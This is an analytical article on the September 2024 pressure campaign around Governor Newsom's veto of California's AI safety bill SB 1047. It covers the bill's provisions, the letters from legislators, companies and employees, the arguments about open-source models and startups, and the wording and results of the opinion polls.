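# The pressure campaign on Governor Newsom over SB 1047, September 2024

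## The bill and the positions taken in August 2024

Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, had until 30 September 2024 to sign or veto Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, had carried it through both houses of the Legislature. AI companies and their employees, investors, actors, unions, pollsters and members of Congress all tried to sway Newsom. He vetoed the bill on 29 September.

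In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and a sponsor is an outside group that promotes it. Senator Scott Wiener's office listed three sponsors for SB 1047 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit. Newsom kept quiet through August. His spokesperson would say only that he would "evaluate this bill on its merits should it reach his desk", the Los Angeles Times reported in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

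### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as it reached Newsom, applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. They also included models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Wiener's office said such models would be substantially more powerful than any that existed then, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, reprinted from the San Francisco Chronicle.

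The bill addressed disasters it called "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; and other harms of comparable severity.

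Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with limited redactions, and have the means to shut the model down. The developer had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not release one that did. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers could not stop employees from reporting dangers to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or punish them for doing so. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could sue for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation.

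Wiener had softened the bill on 15 August, the day it cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee. He dropped a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved some of its functions to the Government Operations Agency. He replaced criminal penalties for perjury, which opponents had used to argue that developers might go to jail, with civil penalties. He also replaced the requirement for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with the less strict "reasonable care", and narrowed the attorney general's power to act before any harm had occurred. The attorney general could still sue over an imminent threat, and could ask a court for an injunction without showing that a threat was imminent, although KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* described the power to act before harm as gone.

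Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that he had made these changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom, since the state faced a large budget deficit. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers.

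### The votes, and why opponents turned to the governor

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August. The Senate, which had to vote again because of the amendments, passed it 30–9 the next day. Accounts written before the count was final give other Assembly totals, including 41–9 and 49–15, but the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 members in favour.

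Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 54 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate. The Senate had passed the bill with three votes more than that, and the Assembly with six fewer. No vote was recorded for 16 Assembly seats, so six more votes were at least conceivable. But some Democrats who support a bill will not vote to override a governor of their own party, and *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) said an override would be unusual and called it "a major hurdle".

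The opponents had lost in the Legislature by wide margins, but Newsom could still stop the bill, probably for good, by vetoing it. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist writing in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, described a veto as their "last, best hope". They had expected to need one. An earlier version of the bill had passed the Senate 32 to 1 in May, and the first prominent appeal for a veto reached Newsom almost two weeks before the Assembly voted.

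### The letter from eight members of Congress

Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives made that appeal in a letter on 15 August. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, organised the letter, and Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters signed it with her. Members of Congress seldom take sides on state bills, and the eight conceded that their letter was "somewhat unusual". If the bill passed the Assembly "in its current form, we would support you vetoing the measure", they wrote, as quoted by Pluribus News.

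According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), the eight members argued that methods for understanding and reducing the risks of AI were "still in their infancy", and that the bill therefore rested on technical standards that did not yet exist. They thought it was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored harms already visible, such as disinformation and non-consensual deepfakes. They also worried about the bill's effect on open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, because a developer cannot control what other people do with a model once it is released. They thought the bill would create "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit".

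The "current form" of the bill changed the day they wrote. On 19 August, two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), responded to the new version in a letter to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly, with a copy to Newsom. They credited Wiener with "great improvements" and said they would support the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for research, but they opposed the bill. Their main complaint was still that the science of AI safety was too immature to support such a restrictive law, and they also said states should defer to Congress on AI. The other six did not sign this second letter, so the letter is weaker evidence of what they thought of the bill Newsom eventually received.

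Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that if California restricted the open release of a dangerous model, someone could release it in another state and Californians would download it anyway. They thought it would be better to control the physical tools that a weapon-maker needs. The point about other states has some force for a person who modifies a model and has no ties to California. It is much weaker for the companies that train the largest models, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its offices or computers were.

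### Nancy Pelosi's statement

Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who represents San Francisco, had not signed the letter of the eight but issued her own statement on 16 August. She wrote that many in Congress thought the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She wanted California to lead in AI in a way that protected consumers, data and intellectual property, and called SB 1047 "more harmful than helpful in that pursuit", as Silicon Republic reported in *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

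Pelosi relied on others for her technical case. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, placed her and her colleagues on the side of Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had argued in an op-ed that the bill would harm smaller developers. Pelosi's own contribution was her standing with Newsom and the party, which she did not usually use in this way. Lovely could find no earlier case in Pelosi's decades in Congress of her opposing a state bill by a fellow Democrat.

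Pelosi criticised the bill again on the radio on 29 August, after the Assembly had voted, as KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* recounts. By then London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener, had also opposed moving ahead with the bill and wanted more work with industry first.

### OpenAI's letter and the reply of two former employees

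On 21 August Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill and copied the letter to Newsom. His main objection was to regulating at the state rather than the federal level (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. He said that states with their own regimes would compete with the federal government for scarce specialists and leave companies with "a patchwork of state laws". He accepted that states could legislate on issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

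Kwon's other argument was economic. He wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He quoted Lofgren, who had warned Wiener in a letter on 7 August of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from the state. Her one example in the letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, was that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. This is evidence that a company may withhold a product from a market with strict rules, but not that companies move their headquarters or staff, which was the part of the warning that bore most on California's economy.

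Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because Kwon objected to a state running the safety protocols, the attorney general's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models, a nine-member state board the bill would have created, but did not say what was wrong with any of them. Brice reported that Wiener called the threat of companies leaving a "tired argument", because a company that left would still have the same duties if it kept serving Californians.

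William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of its policy staff, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), dated 22 August. They said they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely and honestly, and that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by its opposition to the bill.

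Saunders and Kokotajlo rejected the case for federal action, arguing that the federal measures Kwon had praised did not protect whistleblowers and that none would stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They also saw no reason to wait for Congress, since it could always override California later. The bill's text supports them on this last point, because one of its sections gave way to any federal law that pre-empted it. They pointed out that OpenAI had already accepted most of the bill's requirements as voluntary commitments, to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. SB 1047 added a way for the public to see whether companies kept their word, and consequences if they did not. In response to the warning of an exodus, they recalled that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not left.

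Much of the rest of their letter concerned OpenAI's conduct. They wrote that the company had made departing employees sign away the right to criticise it or lose equity worth millions of dollars, and that it had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures. These accusations bear on OpenAI's suggestion that voluntary commitments were working, though they do not show that SB 1047 was well drafted. They also explain why the two cared so much about the whistleblower section, which even Lofgren and Eshoo supported.

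### How far Anthropic went

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, took a position between OpenAI's and Wiener's. On 23 July its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, had written to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that the company would support the bill if legislators amended it. Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, and to give up most enforcement that came before any harm. Wiener's amendments of 15 August included much of what Anthropic had asked for.

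Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August, the same day as Kwon's letter. He described the new version as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). He judged it "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". He did not ask the governor to sign the bill in the letter.

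He thought the bill's greatest benefit was requiring companies to adopt a safety protocol and tell the truth about it. Several leading developers already had such policies, but nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its own. He also expected the bill to give companies a reason to write good protocols, because the quality of a protocol would count in any lawsuit over a disaster. He thought companies like his own could feasibly handle the burden.

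He was concerned that the Government Operations Agency could set binding rules for auditors, and he feared that audits might stray from core safety questions. His other concerns were that the attorney general could still seek injunctions before any harm had happened, and that several of Anthropic's smaller requests, such as more time to report safety incidents and tighter limits on the whistleblower protections, had not been adopted. He expected all of this to be manageable if the state applied the bill with restraint. He also blamed the bill's proponents for part of the opposition, because they had "underrated" until very late the need to minimize burdens on companies.

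Amodei and Kwon started from much the same premise about Washington but drew opposite conclusions. Amodei granted that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government, but he doubted that Congress would act in time and thought serious misuse of AI could be as little as one to three years away. Anthropic's statement that it could comply with the law mattered more for Newsom than the letter's lukewarm tone, because it made it harder to claim that the whole industry found the bill unworkable. Supporters could not fairly say that Anthropic had endorsed the bill, though. Lovely, who was sympathetic to the bill, described the letter as "coming just short" of an endorsement.

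### Elon Musk's endorsement

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI and co-founded OpenAI, went further than Amodei. On 26 August, two days before the Assembly vote, he posted on his social network X that this was "a tough call and will make some people upset", but that "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". His reason was that for more than 20 years he had favoured regulating AI like any other technology that might endanger the public.

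Musk's post favoured passing the bill but did not discuss its text or address the governor. It mattered because Musk owned an AI company to which the bill could apply and had no reason to help Wiener, whom he had publicly insulted in July. Wiener told KQED that the dislike was mutual, but that Musk's position was consistent with his long record on AI safety.

### The interests that critics saw

Critics of each side looked for motives behind its stated reasons. Most of the facts they cited are on the public record, but they inferred the motives.

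The figure most often at issue, $4.2 million, comes from Lovely's analysis for The American Prospect of data from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money. He examined the twenty largest career contributors to each of Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, the three members of Congress whose names headed the letter of 15 August. Leading AI companies and AI investors accounted for more than $2.7 million, and software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill accounted for another $1.5 million. The total includes gifts from those firms' employees and is nearly half of what the three received from their top-twenty contributors. Google, which opposed the bill, was the largest source, at nearly $1 million. Lovely also noted that Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team.

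This total covers the three members' whole careers, so most of the money must have arrived long before anyone had heard of SB 1047. It excludes the other five signers. The three members all represent parts of Silicon Valley, where technology workers are constituents as well as donors, and a representative of such a district might well have opposed the bill without any donations. The donations indicate whom these members had reason to listen to, but they are weak evidence of why the members wrote.

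Critics suggested that Pelosi had financial and family motives for opposing the bill. Her financial disclosure for 2023 valued her household's stocks and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia at between $16 million and $80 million, and in the summer of 2024 her husband bought Nvidia shares worth an estimated $2.4 million. These holdings did not clearly give her a reason to oppose the bill. Google opposed it, but Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position, and Amazon was a backer of Anthropic. Observers also expected Wiener to run for Pelosi's seat in Congress when she retired, possibly against Pelosi's daughter Christine, and the defeat of his best-known bill might have hurt him. When KQED asked Pelosi about this, she said that her opposition "has nothing to do with elections".

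On the supporters' side, Dan Hendrycks connected the bill's sponsor to Elon Musk. He had helped write the bill, directed the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored it, and was a safety adviser to Musk's company xAI. Hendrycks wrote in Time that Musk endorsed the bill days after the two had discussed it. Musk's endorsement is therefore hard to treat as independent. However, xAI would have owed the same duties as rivals such as OpenAI once it trained a model above the threshold, which is a reason to doubt that Musk endorsed the bill to burden them.

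## Open letters for and against signing

### The AI employees' statement

On 9 September, eleven days after the Senate's final vote, more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published a statement supporting SB 1047. They believed "the most powerful AI models may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They also thought it "feasible and appropriate" for the leading companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm and to adopt reasonable safeguards.

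The eight members of Congress had told Newsom that methods for reducing AI risks were still in their infancy, so the feasibility of testing was in dispute. Several signers had worked on AI safety for years and could speak about feasibility from experience, although a feasible test can still miss a danger. Jan Leike had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and Chris Olah had co-founded Anthropic. The most famous signer was Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had left Google, and perhaps the most surprising was Rob Keele, the head of legal at Musk's xAI. Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had answered OpenAI's letter in August, also signed.

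Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put the number of signers at 113, while Axios reported "around 120". Axios was probably rounding, or counting anonymous signers whom others left out, so 113 is the safer minimum. Thirty-seven signers worked for companies that opposed the bill (19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta), according to San Francisco Standard figures that Tech.co quoted. The others included former employees, anonymous signers, and staff of companies that had not opposed the bill, such as Anthropic and xAI.

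The 37 mattered most because opponents had often suggested that people who understood AI rejected the bill. Eight industry and policy groups had told Newsom in August that "so many California technologists" were against it. One signer of a petition for a veto asked him not to "let people regulate AI who have no idea how large language models function". This claim was hard to maintain after 9 September because some of the people building these models had publicly contradicted their employers.

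The statement does not show what most AI workers thought. Its 37 signers were self-selected and made up a tiny part of the workforce of three large companies. Other employees may have agreed but feared for their jobs, or disagreed and seen no reason to write a letter. Only polls of technology workers could begin to settle the question, and pollsters did conduct some.

Several signers had written to Newsom before, so adding up the letters' signatures would count them twice. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell had appealed to the governor and legislative leaders on 7 August, calling the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024).

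### The Hollywood letter

On 24 September, six days before Newsom's deadline, more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published a letter urging him to sign the bill. They included Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill, Pedro Pascal, Shonda Rhimes and J.J. Abrams. *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, an article on the technology news site The Verge, attributes the letter to one of the signers, citing a person in contact with them.

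The signers wrote that serious dangers from AI were no longer science fiction. They had no technical expertise of their own, so they cited and relied on the AI employees' statement. They could offer fame and a relationship with Newsom. They reminded him that "We voted for you" and said they wanted to keep believing he would stand up for everyone and "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024).

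Hamill, Rhimes, Abrams and the actor Alyssa Milano had backed Newsom during the 2021 attempt to recall him, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. But Newsom could not run for governor a third time, so losing their support could hurt him only if he ran for another office.

A week before the letter, Newsom had signed two bills at the Los Angeles headquarters of SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and other performers, which had promoted them. SAG-AFTRA said that one requires performers' informed consent before anyone uses a digital replica of them, and the other protects the voices and likenesses of performers who have died. The Hollywood signers said they were "genuinely grateful" for both. They said SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but "about protecting everyone".

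That made them more credible in one respect, because they were asking for something that would not particularly benefit their own industry. It also left them with less leverage, because Newsom had already given performers the protections their union had fought for and could veto SB 1047 without taking any back. The Verge's contact said some of the celebrities felt that Newsom "has played them" by signing the likeness bills with such fanfare, while many others still trusted him to sign SB 1047. Nothing on the record shows that he planned this.

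The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024) reports that Mark Ruffalo posted an Instagram video asking Newsom not to "bow to the billionaires", and said in the same post that AI could aid terrorist attacks, steal jobs and create deepfakes. Of these dangers, SB 1047 addressed only terrorist attacks.

### Unions, women's groups and the petition

SAG-AFTRA had sent Newsom its own letter two weeks earlier, as had the National Organization for Women (NOW), the largest feminist organisation in the country, and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) first made all three letters public on 11 September.

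SAG-AFTRA's leaders described harms from AI that members had already suffered, including pornographic deepfakes and stolen likenesses, and called SB 1047 "a measured first step". NOW's president, Christian Nunes, wrote that the dangers experts warned of "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". She also reminded Newsom that his record on reproductive rights and equal pay was one reason women had voted for him. Fund Her warned that once companies had built an AI that could think independently, it would be "too late to impose safety guardrails".

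The bill would have done little about deepfakes or stolen likenesses. Nunes told The Verge that she saw it as part of a wider effort to hold big technology companies accountable, which explains the alliance better than the bill's contents do. SAG-AFTRA was tracking 18 other AI bills that year, mostly on issues like replicas and copyright, and had never before backed one outside its own industry. It had about 160,000 members and NOW about 500,000. Organisations of that size might get a governor's attention, but the figures do not measure how many members had an opinion on SB 1047.

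In a letter on 19 September, the president of the National Association of Voice Actors (a smaller performers' group) and a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (a research group) asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and a bill on disclosing AI training data. They wrote that the two bills reflected a "negotiated and consensus based outcome" (NAVA, 2024). SB 1047 had been negotiated, but the opposition to it makes "consensus" hard to defend.

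On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, published *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They reported that over 4,000 supporters had called Newsom's office in September and over 7,000 people had signed a petition. They also claimed the support of more than 180 artists, more than 70 academic researchers and several large unions.

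Accountable Tech (2024) said the "global petition" it ran had over 7,300 signatures. An unknown share of the signers therefore lived outside California and could not vote for or against Newsom. The group said it had also directed nearly 100 calls and more than 550 emails to his office in the days before the veto. The sponsors are the only source for the figure of 4,000 calls. Even if it is exact, it measures how well they could mobilise people who already agreed with them.

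### Who asked for a veto

Business groups had written earlier, mostly in late August, before the Legislature passed the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated 22 August, asked Newsom to veto the bill "should it pass the legislature". The next day, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce sent the Assembly *Floor Alert* (2024), which asked members to vote no and is the most detailed statement of the business case.

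Eight groups wrote to Newsom on 27 August, the day before the Assembly vote: the Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) gives the exact date, while the copy that NetChoice (2024) posted is dated only "August 2024". They wrote after Wiener's amendments of 15 August, so they were objecting to essentially the bill that Newsom received.

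Individuals could sign an online *Open Letter* headed "Please Veto Senate Bill 1047". Its last update is dated 16 September 2023, which must be an error for 2024, since Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The list of signers has 228 entries, at least four of them duplicates. Most signers were startup founders, investors and engineers, but prominent academics also signed, including Ion Stoica of Berkeley, Surya Ganguli of Stanford and Yann LeCun of New York University. LeCun had shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was also Meta's chief AI scientist. On 11 September, The Verge had named him as an endorser of the bill, apparently by mistake.

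Only five people who signed the petition for a veto gave OpenAI, Google or Meta as their employer, compared with the 37 who signed the employees' statement in favour. The comparison is rough, because the statement was aimed at staff of AI companies, while anyone could sign the petition. The two lists show that experts were divided, but not in what proportion.

### Federal work and hypothetical harms

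The U.S. Chamber argued that SB 1047 was premature and would "duplicate the federal efforts". As an example, the California Chamber cited draft guidance on managing AI risks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had released in July. It also cited the voluntary commitments many of its members had made to the White House.

Wiener had answered much the same complaint from Lofgren before the business groups wrote. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) argued that the bill would build on NIST's work, because it referred to NIST standards and industry best practice and could change as they did. He added that anyone who waited for completely clear standards would never legislate. Bengio and colleagues thought federal agencies had recently become weaker because the Supreme Court had ended the practice of deferring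 to their reading of unclear laws.

The word "duplicate" does not fit well, because the federal measures the business groups named were voluntary and SB 1047 would have been binding. Their concern that other states would pass conflicting laws, which OpenAI also raised, had more merit, since Wiener could not prevent that as a California legislator.

The eight groups also called the bill's harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties. They cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. But the bill was largely about people misusing models, and a person who wants to build a weapon does not need a model that learns by itself. The lack of past disasters is also weak evidence about more powerful future models. Supporters could not prove that the danger was near, either. Bengio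 and colleagues conceded that its "exact nature and timing" were uncertain but argued that it was probable enough to justify safety tests.

### Open-source developers

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 1047 would make such a company liable even if a stranger later trained the model on data about biological weapons. It compared this to holding an engine's designer responsible for every dangerous car that someone else builds around the engine. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA who signed the petition for a veto, expected large organisations to find it "far too risky" to release their weights.

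Supporters replied that the bill already allowed for this. Wiener had told Lofgren that a developer had to be able to shut down a model only while the model was in its possession. Writing on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Nathan Calvin explained two other limits in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model became the responsible developer in place of the original one. The original developer was liable only for harm its model had caused or "materially enabled", so it was not liable for a crime that the criminal could have committed without the model.

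The California Chamber was wrong to describe developers as "automatically liable", because the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. But part of the objection holds. The original developer would have stayed responsible for a modified model if the changes cost less than $10 million, and removing a model's safeguards can cost far less than that. Before releasing a covered model openly, a company would have had to consider what strangers could cheaply turn it into, and it could not have corrected a mistake afterwards. The bill would therefore have made open release riskier than keeping a model private. Whether that was a flaw in the bill or its purpose depends on how dangerous one expects such models to be.

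The bill's effect would not have been immediate. In July, Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that no publicly released model had yet reached the bill's computing threshold.

Some of the open-source criticism also predates the final text. The browser maker Mozilla and two open-source AI organisations, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, wrote to Wiener on 8 August about the bill "as currently written", a week before he added the permanent $10 million threshold. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that promotes open AI, first objected in May, but it repeated its concerns in a later statement on a possible veto. The amendments had evidently not satisfied it.

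### Startups

Opponents also argued that the bill threatened small companies. Wiener replied that it did not apply to them, since hardly any startup could spend $100 million on training one model. He added that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary law, whatever the developer's size, and that only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047.

The California Chamber warned of a less direct effect on startups, which often build products on models that larger companies give away. If those companies stopped, startups would lose "the possibility of building on the latest, more capable AI models." Wiener's threshold does not address this concern, because the harm would come from a decision by Meta or another large developer. But the opponents did not show how likely such a decision was. The U.S. Chamber cited its own finding that nearly a third of small businesses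 in California used AI, which is weak evidence of how many depended on open models large enough for the bill to cover.

Startups disagreed about SB 1047. Its sponsors listed Imbue, Magic and Notion as supporters, while Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote that his company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. Moving would not have changed any legal duties the company might have had under the bill.

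### Vague duties

The eight groups complained that companies could not be sure which models the bill covered. The $100 million threshold depended on the "average market prices of cloud compute", and they pointed out that this average is hard to calculate because large customers negotiate private discounts. The criticism was fair for models close to the threshold but mattered less for those far above or below it.

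The California Chamber objected that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, in which software sends fraudulent messages. It did not mention that a campaign would have counted only if it did harm on the scale of a disaster. It had a stronger point when it asked what "reasonable care" would mean for a developer that could never rule out a biological weapon. Calvin replied that reasonable care is the most common standard in liability law, and that the bill now listed factors for judging it, such as the quality of a developer's safety protocol. Courts would still have had to decide what those factors meant for a technology with almost no case law.

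Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, thought this uncertainty would make AI less safe. In a message attached to the petition for a veto, he predicted that companies would copy one another because that would be easiest to defend in court, and that new approaches to safety would become a legal risk. Amodei expected that, under the same standard, companies would compete to write better protocols. Both predictions are plausible, and which is right would depend largely on whether courts treated common industry practice as good enough.

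## What the opinion polls asked and found

Pollsters asked voters about SB 1047 at least seven times between May and September 2024, and the share in favour ranged from 28 to 78 percent. Question wording accounts for much of that spread. Groups with a stake in the bill ran or commissioned all seven polls.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned the first poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank whose stated mission includes pressuring lawmakers to regulate AI, ran three polls over the summer. The first two of these appeared in AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* and *Poll*, and The American Prospect reported the third in late August.

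On the other side, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported a poll that Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, had conducted and the California Chamber of Commerce was promoting. In September, the polling company YouGov ran a national survey for Economic Security Project Action, published as *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). AIPI designed the last poll, reported in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill.

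| Poll | Run for | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Margin of error | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | ±3.5 | 77% | – | – |
| AIPI | itself | 9 July | 1,000 California voters | ±5.2 | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| AIPI | itself | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | ±4.9 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
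| Bold Decision, in Rosenblatt | California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | ±3.09 | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| AIPI, in The American Prospect | itself | released by 28 August | Californians | ±4.2 | 70% | – | – |
| YouGov | Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | ±3.1 | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | themselves | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | ±3.5 | 62% | 25% | 13% |

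"Neither" covers answers of "not sure" and "neutral". For the AIPI polls of early August and September it is the remainder.

### The Chamber's question

The Chamber's poll was the only one in which more people opposed the bill than supported it. Its respondents first read that experts expected AI to bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, an implausible number for a state with about 18 million payroll jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency to determine how AI models could be developed, and that "small startup companies" could face fines in the tens of millions for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that some people thought such rules would drive companies and jobs out of the state. The poll then asked whether they supported or opposed the bill "given everything you just read".

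The question included nothing about safety tests, cyberattacks or biological weapons, and no reason to support the bill. Pollsters call this a push question because its wording steers people towards one answer. Wiener told The American Prospect that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

The Chamber's Denise Davis told the magazine that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the penalties developers could face. The fines could indeed have been large, with a maximum of more than $10 million for even a first violation. But hardly any startup could afford to train a model the bill covered, and her defence does not explain why the question named startups as the ones who would pay.

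The bill still included the proposed agency when Bold Decision asked respondents about it. Wiener removed the agency on 15 August, three days after the interviews ended. The Chamber still promoted the result at the end of the month, just before the final floor votes.

Rosenblatt also wrote that voters had expressed "great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hold back innovation and cost jobs, but none of the five questions he published asked whether they thought so. The question on the bill included the claim about jobs, but voters could oppose the bill after reading that claim without sharing the concern.

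A Democratic strategist with no ties to the bill told The American Prospect it was surprising that the Chamber had "only managed 46 percent opposition" with such wording. More than a quarter of respondents supported the bill despite having heard no argument for it. The poll is poor evidence that Californians opposed SB 1047, but it suggests that many had no settled opinion and would judge the bill by whatever description they were given.

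### What the sponsors' questions left out

The sponsors' two polls leaned in the bill's favor. YouGov's September poll described the bill in almost the same words as Binder's May poll. Under that description, companies developing the most powerful AI systems would have to test them for safety risks before release. If a test showed that a system could be used to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, for example, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards", and the attorney general could hold it accountable if it did not.

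This was a much more accurate account of the bill than the Chamber's. But neither question included any argument against the bill or mentioned audits, costs or open-source developers, and a respondent who knew nothing else would probably have little reason to object to reasonable safeguards against biological weapons. After David Binder Research told people more about the bill's core provisions, support rose from 77 to 82 percent.

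Republicans' answers suggest how much it mattered that the sponsors' polls left out opponents' arguments. In those polls, 73 percent of Republicans (Binder) and 71 percent (YouGov) supported the bill. In AIPI's polls of July, early August and September, which all included opponents' arguments, Republican support was 44, 57 and 53 percent. Democratic support varied less. It was 82 and 85 percent in the sponsors' polls and between 68 and 72 percent in AIPI's. The comparison is imperfect because YouGov polled the whole country and AIPI's questions differed in other ways too.

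### From 78 to 80 percent

The best-known figure from these polls is that 80 percent of voters wanted Newsom to sign the bill. It comes from a YouGov question that asked whether he should sign or reject it and offered no other answer; the other 20 percent chose reject. YouGov had first asked whether people supported the bill, with "not sure" as an option. On that question, 78 percent were in favour, 12 percent were against and 10 percent were not sure.

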